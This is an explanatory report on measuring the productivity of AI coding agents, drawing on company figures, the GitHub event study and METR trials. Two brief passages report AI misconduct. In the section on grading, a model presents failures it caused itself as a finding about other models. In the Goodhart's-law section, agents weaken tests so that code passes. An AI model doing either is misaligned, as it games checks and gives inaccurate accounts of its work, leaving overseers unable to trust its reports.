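### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports how much the company's own staff use Codex, its coding agent. In June 2026, the 99th-percentile user among staff who used Codex on a given day regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns that day. Sixty hours requires an average of 2.5 agents working around the clock, or 7.5 during an eight-hour day. Because the figure adds up turns, it should exclude the time agents spend waiting for their next instruction.

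The same publication also reports estimates of human time, in hours that readers could easily confuse with these. In May, 25.6% of individual customers in a sample made at least one request for work that, by a model's estimate, would take a person more than eight hours. An agent might finish the same work in 40 minutes, so these estimates do not belong in a total of agent time. OpenAI advises treating them "as directional rather than exact".

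The second set covers the research organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent hours for each eight-hour human day and notes that this does not mean one AI did three days of research in one.

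The average probably hides large differences between researchers. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, while the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If hours are distributed roughly like spending, a minority of researchers accounts for most of them, and the typical researcher's ratio is well below the average of 3.1. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

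OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, and the number is growing. This figure uses each person's peak for the day and includes subagents. The invented developer would be counted because of just 12 minutes at that peak. So would a researcher whose only request of the day went to an agent that split it among four subagents. The trend is informative as long as the definition stays the same, but the level is a poor measure of how many pieces of work people are following.

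Each company's figures measure something slightly different:

| Figure | What it covers | Time waiting for a person | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agent hours per employee hour (Wilmers and colleagues) | Sessions run by Anthropic's staff | Leaves out waits over 30 minutes | Included |
| More than 60 agent hours a day (OpenAI) | Codex turns of the heaviest 1% of daily users on its staff | Left out between turns | Not stated |
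| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Agents' running time in the research organisation | Not stated | Included, according to eWeek |
| Four or more agents at once (OpenAI) | Each researcher's peak for the day | Not stated | Included |

In August, Anthropic's research organisation reported 19 agent hours per human hour and OpenAI's reported 3.1, a sixfold difference between two laboratories doing similar work. Part of the difference may be real, but much of it could depend on how waiting time is counted. If 80% of Anthropic's 19 hours were waiting time, which is a speculative assumption, 3.8 would remain, not far from OpenAI's figure. The reported figures are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the companies.

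OpenAI's publication also gives some idea of how much human attention agents' hours require. An automatic classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and only tasks whose outcome it could determine were counted. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so some of the credit belongs to the person who stepped in. The figure does not show whether a typical intervention was a one-line answer or an hour of repairs.

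### From agent hours to output

Agent hours are an input, like hours worked in the formula for labour productivity. If they double while output stays the same, the agents have become half as productive. Six agent hours per employee hour therefore does not mean that a company has the equivalent of seven times its former workforce.

Agent hours are also an odd input because they fall when the technology improves. If a faster model did each of the invented developer's 48 runs in six minutes instead of 12, agent time would drop from 9.6 hours to 4.8, and its ratio to human hours from 1.2 to 0.6, although the agents had done the same work. Changes in the setup have a similar effect. After Blahunka reorganised the agents' work, the next run produced twice as many features, which nobody could have predicted from the hours. A company that tracks agent time from year to year needs to record which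 models it used and how fast they were.

Agent hours also include failed work. The invented developer's agents submitted 12 changes, of which eight lasted. If each change took 0.8 agent hours, then 3.2 of the 9.6 hours went into the four that the team rejected or later reverted. Extra checking adds hours too. Blahunka's two reviewers examined the same change at the same time, which may have improved the features but did not increase their number.

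In Anthropic's figures, agent hours appear to have grown faster than output. The combined hours of interactive and autonomous agents had only just passed human hours in March, so interactive agent hours must have grown at least sixfold by August. Commits per engineer rose about fivefold over a longer period, starting in December. The comparison is rough because the hours cover the whole company and the commits cover only its engineers. Commits are also a poor measure of output.

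Both companies warn against drawing the stronger conclusion. OpenAI writes that counts of code and experiments are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as those counts rise. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and hold back the rest. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that available computing power had also grown. These warnings are easily lost when the figures are repeated elsewhere. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what more capable models are worth to businesses, uses the 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of work that becomes worth doing.

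METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) separates evidence of AI's contribution to the inputs of AI research from evidence of any acceleration in the capabilities that the research produces. Attributing progress to AI would also require estimating how much came from human researchers and from additional computing power. The results become visible only once a new model has the capabilities. METR also warns that reports of AI's contributions are biased towards successes.

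Hochstein also objects that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A factory owner worries about an idle machine because it cost a lot to buy, and an employer pays for an employee's idle hours. An agent waiting for an answer costs almost nothing, because providers charge mainly for the text a model reads and writes. An 80% waiting share may therefore not be a problem.

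The waiting share is also easy to lower without getting more done. If the invented developer closed one session and put the same 48 runs through the other three, waiting would fall from 60% of open time to 47%, but the agents would still do 9.6 hours of work and the developer would still give them six hours of attention. Waiting does harm when it delays something that a customer or colleague needs, but measuring that harm requires timing the delivery of the work.

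## Choosing what counts as output

On the invented day, the developer submitted 12 changes, the team accepted 9, and 8 lasted. Over eight hours at work, that comes to 1.5, 1.1 or 1.0 changes an hour. The choice among these figures matters more with agents, because agents make it very easy to submit more work but not nearly as easy to produce work that lasts.

### From lines of code to customers

Software teams record their work in units of increasing size. A commit is a set of related edits that a developer saves with a short description and the team can later undo as a unit. Developers usually commit to a separate copy of the program, called a branch, so that unfinished work doesn't disturb their colleagues. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a request to merge the branch into the shared program. Colleagues read the code, ask for any corrections, and accept or reject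 it. Each of the invented developer's 12 changes is a pull request. From time to time the team packages the program as a release, a numbered version for people to install.

| Measure | What it captures | How agents inflate it | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Amount of text added or altered | Wordy code, needless rewriting | At once |
| Commits | Steps that seemed worth saving | Saving after every small step | At once |
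| Pull requests | Work that somebody considers ready | Splitting one task into several, submitting work nobody asked for | The same day |
| Accepted work | Work that passed the team's review | Hurried reviewers, or agents approving other agents' work | Hours to days |
| Lasting work | Work that held up | Code that nobody uses or rereads, which survives by default | After a fixed period, such as 90 days |
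| Releases | Work delivered to users | Smaller and more frequent versions | Weeks to months |
| Use by customers | Work that somebody wanted | Traffic from other agents instead of people | Months |

The measures lower in the table are harder to inflate, but they take longer to become available and depend on more people. A release combines the work of a whole team, and its sales also depend on price and advertising. Lasting work is usually the best measure of one person's productivity, because it is the lowest measure in the table that a manager can trace to individual sessions. Accepted work can serve as an early estimate of lasting work. Releases and use are better for judging a team or a firm.

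The fivefold rise in commits per engineer at Anthropic therefore belongs near the top of the table. The share of code that AI writes, another popular figure, doesn't belong in the table, because it could rise to 100% without anyone producing more software. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates from more than 30 million commits that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States.

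### How a large gain in code becomes a small gain in releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, shows most clearly how much these measures can differ. It combined public records of the developers' work with confidential usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to compare three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, take on a whole task and return a pull request.

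The study is a matched event study, which means that it follows people before and after an event, here their first use of a tool, and compares them with similar people who did not experience it. Each adopter's match was a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Demirer and colleagues went back a year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. In simplified form, the estimate for each week is:

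effect = (adopter's output ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's output ÷ match's earlier average)

The earlier average covers the 11 weeks before adoption. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
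| Files edited | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by 180%, while projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. These totals add up effects from different groups of adopters, some from 2022 and some from 2025. The figure for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. Excluding them from commits too reduces that gain to about 145%, so the like-for-like gap between commits and releases is a little narrower. "Projects" here means the number of separate programs a developer contributed to in a week, finished or not.

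Demirer and colleagues lacked the two measures most useful for judging an individual. They counted the pull requests that developers opened but not how many a team merged, and they had no data on reverts or rework. Their results therefore can't separate gains lost because reviewers rejected the work from gains lost because good work was waiting for a release.

As at Anthropic, developers may have adopted a tool just when they were about to get busy. To find out how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed a short spike in commits and no lasting gain. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits. Docker itself may make developers more productive, so busyness could explain an increase of roughly 23% at most, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

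Adopters and their matches also followed similar trends before adoption. Among people who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect grew sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, as one would expect if the tool were causing it.

The autocomplete estimate also fits the experimental evidence. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that a coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 36% rise in commits is within one standard error of that result. This supports the method for autocomplete but doesn't confirm the much larger estimates for agents.

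**Limits.** The percentages describe the average developer, not the developers' combined output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. This matters here because the least active developers gained most. For the most active quarter, the three effects on commits add up to 90%, half the headline figure. An employer whose developers write code all day should expect a gain closer to 90%.

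The release figures come from a much smaller group. The method divides by a developer's earlier average, so it drops anyone who released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. Only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters remained. Someone who shipped a first product thanks to an agent would not appear in the results. The gain varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

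The study covers public projects, so it mostly leaves out software that firms write for their own use. The company's internal records offer some reassurance because, although public traces identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, those people did 73% of their agent work in public. The data on developers end in March 2026, before many of that year's model improvements.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether the extra software reached anyone. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Browser extensions in Google's Chrome store more than doubled from their 2023 level, and Google's app store for phones recovered modestly after years of decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

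Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell in all three stores with usage data. The share of new Apple apps that failed to collect even ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The data fit two explanations, that the additional apps may be poor or that people may have no more time to discover apps than before. Ratings and downloads are also a crude guide to value, because an app that saves 30 people an hour a week would look like a failure.

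### Why more agent output adds less and less

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production in six layers, from lines of code to releases. At each layer after the first, output depends on what arrives from the layer below and on the effort spent at that layer, for example on reviewing and combining the pieces. If the layer below delivers A times as much and effort stays the same, the layer's output grows by the factor G:

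G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight θ is the percentage by which a layer's output rises when its input from below rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is zero, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, where extra frames are useless without wheels. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

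For a simple illustration, suppose that agents' output and human effort have equal weight, so θ is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. Doubling the agents' output then gives:

G = [0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

The total rises by 21%. With unlimited agent output, the first term in the brackets disappears, leaving 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Unless people also put in more effort, more agent output can raise the total by at most 26%.

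| Agents' output | Human effort | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Unchanged | +21% |
| Tripled | Unchanged | +24% |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | +26% |
| Doubled | 10% more | +32% |
| Doubled | Doubled | +100% |

If the hypothetical developer's work followed this pattern, doubling the agents' output would raise the number of lasting changes from 8 to 9.7, and adding more agents would never raise it much above 10. After the doubling, 10% more human effort would yield 9% more output. A team in that position gains more from speeding up review than from opening another agent session.

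The published estimate uses a different weight, about 0.75, and chains the layers together. Demirer and colleagues took the 228% gain in lines from autocomplete as given and chose the weight and elasticity that best fit the gains at the five layers above it. The fitted formula predicts gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% from files up to releases, compared with measured gains of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. It also predicts that an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by about 9%, which implies that by 2022 a tool that only writes code had already produced nearly all the gain in releases it could.

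Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts for a tool of that kind, and autonomous agents did the same for pull requests. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help at the later layers, so the limit moves as agents take over more of the reviewing and assembling. The limit would disappear only if every layer could run without human effort.

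The value of 0.25 is rough. It comes from fitting two numbers to five data points, all for autocomplete, and assumes that every layer works the same way. The model also holds human effort fixed at the later layers, although developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing. The case for a low elasticity depends largely on the steep fall from lines to files. If some of the 228% was padding, the true fall was gentler and the elasticity higher. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers using autocomplete accept or reject each suggestion, but developers may well accept a longer passage than they would have typed. The researchers themselves describe the exercise as suggestive.

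### Adjusting for quality

A count of finished work treats good and bad pieces alike. A quality adjustment gives each piece a weight:

quality-adjusted output = sum of (size of each piece × its quality, from 0 to 1)

The simplest version is to count lasting changes, which treats every piece as the same size and scores its quality as either 1 or 0. This gives 8 for the invented day, so counting the 12 submissions overstates the result by half, and counting the 9 acceptances overstates it by an eighth.

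Treating all tasks as the same size is acceptable for a rough count but can mislead when agents take over the small jobs. The eight lasting changes would have taken 20 hours without agents, an average of 2.5 hours each, but some might be one-line repairs and others whole features. Colleagues can assign sizes before they see the agent's result, since a thousand lines of code make a task look large. The value of the work also depends on whether anyone would have done it without agents.

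**Acceptance tests.** Before work starts, whoever orders it can write down what it must do. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a trade-press account, describes how the freelance marketplace Upwork did this for 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Experts wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labelled them critical, important, optional or pitfalls. An AI model completed a job only if its work met every critical and important criterion. Under this rule, minor strengths can't make up for a serious fault, as they can in an average score. Upwork left out open-ended work, where criteria written in advance are most likely to miss something.

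**Grading against an employer's standard.** Epoch AI listed what it expects from its own staff on tasks such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded AI models against those lists. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two models met 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a 65% score is still a failure, because a manager would have sent back every one of those pieces of work from an employee.

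The missing items can also be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have accepted that claim.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores. A benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for grading the work itself. The models worked alone in these tests, but a person who supervises agents can fix their mistakes before submitting anything. By October, the models' basic charts needed so little fixing that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated the work.

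An employer who borrows this method should keep graders from knowing which pieces agents worked on, because graders who distrust AI may mark its work down and those who championed its purchase may mark it up. Each quarter, the employer could draw a random sample of accepted work, mix in comparable pieces that people made without agents, remove names and other signs of origin, and have two graders score everything separately. If the graders often disagree, the standard is too vague to support a comparison. Models should not do this grading alone, because a model may overlook the same faults as the agent whose work it grades.

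**Reverts and rework.** Later events provide a check that needs no graders. The team picks a fixed window, such as 90 days, and follows every accepted change for exactly that long:

lasting share = accepted changes neither reverted nor redone within the window ÷ all accepted changes

Every change should be tracked for the same length of time. If a team checks on 1 December which of the year's changes have been reverted, November's work will look better than June's simply because June's has had longer to fail. With a 90-day window, October's figure is not final until the end of January. Teams that can't wait that long could also report a two-week figure, after using older work to check how closely it predicts the 90-day one.

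"Redone" needs a definition too. A sensible rule would count a change as redone if somebody replaces more than half of it to correct it. The reason for the replacement matters because programmers also rewrite sound code whenever the product needs something new, and counting those rewrites would make ordinary development look like failure. A manager's decision to cancel a feature shouldn't count against the developer either.

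On the invented day, the lasting share was 8 out of 9, or 89%. One day is too short to judge anyone, since one more or one fewer revert would move the figure by 11 points. Twenty such days would give 180 accepted changes, 20 of them failures, and a standard error of about 2.3 points. Even then, the share would cover only failures that somebody noticed, so the number of serious flaws reviewers miss needs a separate measurement.

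### An example from tax advice

The same kinds of measure exist outside software, but there is less evidence about them. A tax adviser who works with agents could count pages drafted, opinions finished, opinions a senior colleague signed, opinions that needed no later correction, or money clients saved.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments for testing agents, includes one for a client named Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But the seller must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, which she would need to know if the sale fell through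 and she had to find another buyer.

Everything the agent wrote about the two dates was right, so the answer would probably pass an accuracy check, and a busy senior colleague might sign it. Any harm from the omission would come in late 2027, long after a 90-day window had closed. Offices whose mistakes surface slowly need a longer window or, more practically, a blind review by someone who looks for omissions as well as errors. Surge AI sells data and tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing where agents fall short, but the example can be judged on its own merits.

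### When the measure becomes a target

A measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for raising it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Pull requests are a fair sign of useful work as long as developers open them only when they have something to deliver. If bonuses depend on the count, developers have a reason to split the same work into more pull requests. Splitting used to take some effort, which limited the damage. Now a developer can ask agents to split each change into five, which turns the 12 submissions of the hypothetical day into 60 and adds work only for the reviewers.

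The later measures are harder to game, but they can still be gamed in many ways. Two colleagues under pressure to raise accepted work can approve each other's changes without reading them. Someone judged on lasting work can avoid risky tasks, delay a revert until the window has closed, or correct a bad change with a series of small repairs that each fall below the threshold for rework. Such repairs can raise the score, because each counts as a new change that lasted. Agents can also distort the figures without anyone intending it, as when an agent told to make a program pass its tests weakens the tests.

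The best protection is to record several measures and compare them. On the invented day, there are 1.5 submissions for every lasting change. If that ratio climbs to 3, either the agents are producing more waste or somebody is padding the count, and checking a few dozen changes should show which. A manager can also keep individual counts out of pay decisions and choose the changes for blind grading at random after the work is done, so that nobody knows in advance which ones to polish.

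## Comparing with work done without agents

The eight lasting changes in the invented day are weak evidence of how much the agents helped. That depends on what the same developer would have produced in the same period without agents (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe this, because the developer worked that day only once. Every estimate of a gain therefore relies on a substitute, such as other people, other days, other tasks or somebody's guess.

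Colleagues who don't use agents are an obvious comparison group, but often a poor one. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that social scientists who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automatic grader scored their work higher. Anthropic also gave Claude Code to 400 randomly selected researchers who had not yet adopted an agent. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers, though six months is a short time to produce a paper. Still, productive researchers may try new tools sooner, so some of the voluntary adopters' lead probably came from a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out.

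Random assignment removes this bias, as long as people accept the condition they are assigned. METR has been trying to run such experiments with software developers since early 2025, and agents have made the experiments steadily harder to run.

### A trial that found a slowdown

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large, mature projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, split any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with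 AI built in, and the Claude models of the time.

Because chance assigned the tasks, each developer served as their own comparison, and 246 tasks from 16 people were enough to detect a moderate effect. Fixing the list before the coin toss also meant that wordier code or smaller pull requests could not pass for extra output. The measure was simply time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

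In the trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the trial measured is a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates of their gains.

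The slowdown was measured among developers who knew their code extremely well, on projects with strict standards, using tools that are now obsolete. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or would continue to slow developers in this one. The times were also self-reported, although the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to check how people worked. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, so the task lists were not entirely neutral.

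### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

That habit undermined METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them an unreliable signal.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed factor |
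|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The last column is 1 divided by the relative time, so a task that takes 19% longer is done at 0.84 times the speed. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the data don't rule out a small slowdown, even taken at face value.

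METR had several reasons not to take these results at face value. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when random assignment ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

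One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, plus two of these 20-hour tasks. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a reduction of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial would measure a reduction of 10%. Because of this selection, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on these developers' gains, though it notes that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

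Developers who ran agents also couldn't say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. Randomising more tasks would not have helped, since the error was in the time measurements. Some developers said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, or that they now chose different kinds of task.

### Estimating the missing comparison from transcripts

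If people won't work without AI, a researcher can leave them alone and estimate how long their work would have taken by hand. Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of the organisation's technical staff had produced in January 2026. The result is a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time the finished work would have taken without AI ÷ human time spent on it with AI

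The calculation has four steps.

1. A model shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the changes to the code in full.
2. A stronger model identifies which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful part. Failed and abandoned work counts as zero. So does work that exists only because of the agents, such as setting them up or fixing trivial bugs they introduced.
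3. The human time is the number of ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, with each window counted once however many sessions were active.
4. Dividing the two totals gives a factor for each person and day, and the days then give an average and a margin of error for each person.

Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 estimates made by people. Four staff members had made 26 of these from their own transcripts, and another had made the other eight from only the finished pull requests and issues. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones. That is accurate enough to tell a factor of 10 from a factor of 1, but not a factor of 3 from a factor of 4.

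The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, including the margins of error. People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher ones:

| Staff member | Average main agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
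| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The averages leave out subagents and any time when no session was active. Much of the pattern depends on A, who often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could run alone for one to three hours. Among D, E and F the order reverses, and F, who ran the most agents of the three, has the lowest factor. A also spent far more time with the tool than anyone else, so skill, enthusiasm or the type of project could explain the difference just as well as concurrency. Multiplying A's hours by A's factor gives roughly 130 hours of unaided work a day, which is hard to take literally as the work A would otherwise have had to do.

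Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, for several reasons. People use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. Of eight pull requests in the validation sample, all from one person, about three and a half were such work, and they made up 47% of the estimated unaided time. People also specialise, so they would have finished their usual tasks faster than the generic engineer on whom the model's estimates are based. The model tends to count work as successful when a user leaves without complaining, and it misses cases where a later session undid the work. In most of the 34 checks, its time estimate was longer than the human one. Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up for a few days, and every estimate was below the factor calculated for them.

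The factor also covers only the hours people spend with the tool. Someone who works four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four more in meetings has a factor of 2.5 for the whole day. The factor is not a strict upper bound on the gain over the whole day, because people might save even more time with an AI tool that the transcripts don't cover, although Deng doubts that this applied to METR's staff.

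Epoch AI adapted the method to finished code, which outsiders can obtain more easily than transcripts. It had three models estimate how long pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an unaided person. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours' worth of output rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but on the median one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An employer can therefore use the method to follow a trend, provided the model and its instructions stay the same, but should quote a wide range with any estimate of hours.

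### Faster work and more valuable work

Both versions of the method measure how long the work would have taken, but an employer cares more about what the work is worth. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both, and it published the results in May. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast with AI, but three questions about the value of their work gave median multiples of only 1.4 to 2. One of these questions asked how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

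These numbers are weak. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them, and judged both claims overstated. The gap between speed and value is more believable than either figure, because the same people answered both kinds of question and any general optimism would raise both figures.

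The gap arises because a large speedup on one task raises the average, even though that task may matter little. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else at the usual speed. The average speed over the week is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times the usual speed.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) puts limits on how far the two can diverge. Consider an engineer who splits an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The old workload of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still gives each activity four hours, the new workload is four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain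 in value lies between the two:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The old tasks give too low a figure because they ignore the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The new tasks give too high a figure because the engineer would never have chosen that mix without AI. The gap between the two figures widens as the speed-up grows. If AI made a pull request five times faster, from five hours to one, the two figures would be 67% and 200%. In the extreme case, people do a task only because AI has made it quick, which METR calls a "Cadillac task".

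In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive the inequality for someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. Real developers may instead overestimate how much AI helps, as in the 2025 trial, or build tools for fun, and then the order can reverse.

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula:

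gain in research output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If coding takes half the time, an eightfold gain in code gives a gain in research of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain would be smaller if the code is wordier. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold gain by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a gain in research of about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which others at METR dispute. Kwa also guesses that some of the code people would never have written by hand is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

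### One day, five answers

The invented day can illustrate the effect of these choices. The eight lasting changes would have taken 20 hours without agents, including 8 hours on work that nobody would have done without them. Two hours of the working day went to meetings and similar work, which takes equally long with or without agents.

| Method | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each session, added up | 20 ÷ 24 | 0.83 |
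| Attention time only | 20 ÷ 6 | 3.3 |
| Whole day | (20 + 2) ÷ 8 | 2.75 |
| Whole day, extra work at half value | (12 + 4 + 2) ÷ 8 | 2.25 |
| Whole day, extra work at zero value | (12 + 2) ÷ 8 | 1.75 |

Timing each session from open to close makes a large gain look like a slowdown. METR's 2025 trial also found a slowdown, but the one here comes entirely from counting the same hours several times.

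METR's transcript method would put the gain at 3.3. The developer spends 7.5 minutes on a run and then turns to the next. If the developer sends a message at the end of each 7.5 minutes, every one of the 36 ten-minute windows in the six hours contains at least one message, and the method counts six hours of human time. If a developer read for 25 minutes without typing, the method could miss one or two windows and overstate the gain.

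The factor of 3.3 describes only the hours spent with agents. Anyone deciding on staffing needs the figure for the whole day, because meetings still take up part of it. That figure is between 1.75 and 2.75, depending on how much the extra work was worth, which is for the people who use the tool or benefit from the cleanup to judge. If Kwa's range of 5% to 20% of normal value applied, the factor would be 1.8 to 1.95.

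METR's inequality suggests that this may be too harsh. Without agents, the developer would have done six hours of the more valuable work and two hours of meetings. If agents speed up that work by the same factor of 3.3, the same day's work would take 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 hours, a gain of 8 ÷ 3.8 = 2.1. A developer who chose tasks well should have gained at least that much in value. A factor of 1.75 would mean that the developer had spent time on worthless extras that could have gone to the backlog. This does happen, but an analyst who values the extras at zero is judging the developer's choices as well as the work. If agents help less with the old tasks than with the new ones, as seems likely, the lower limit falls below 2.1.

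### Designs that could still work

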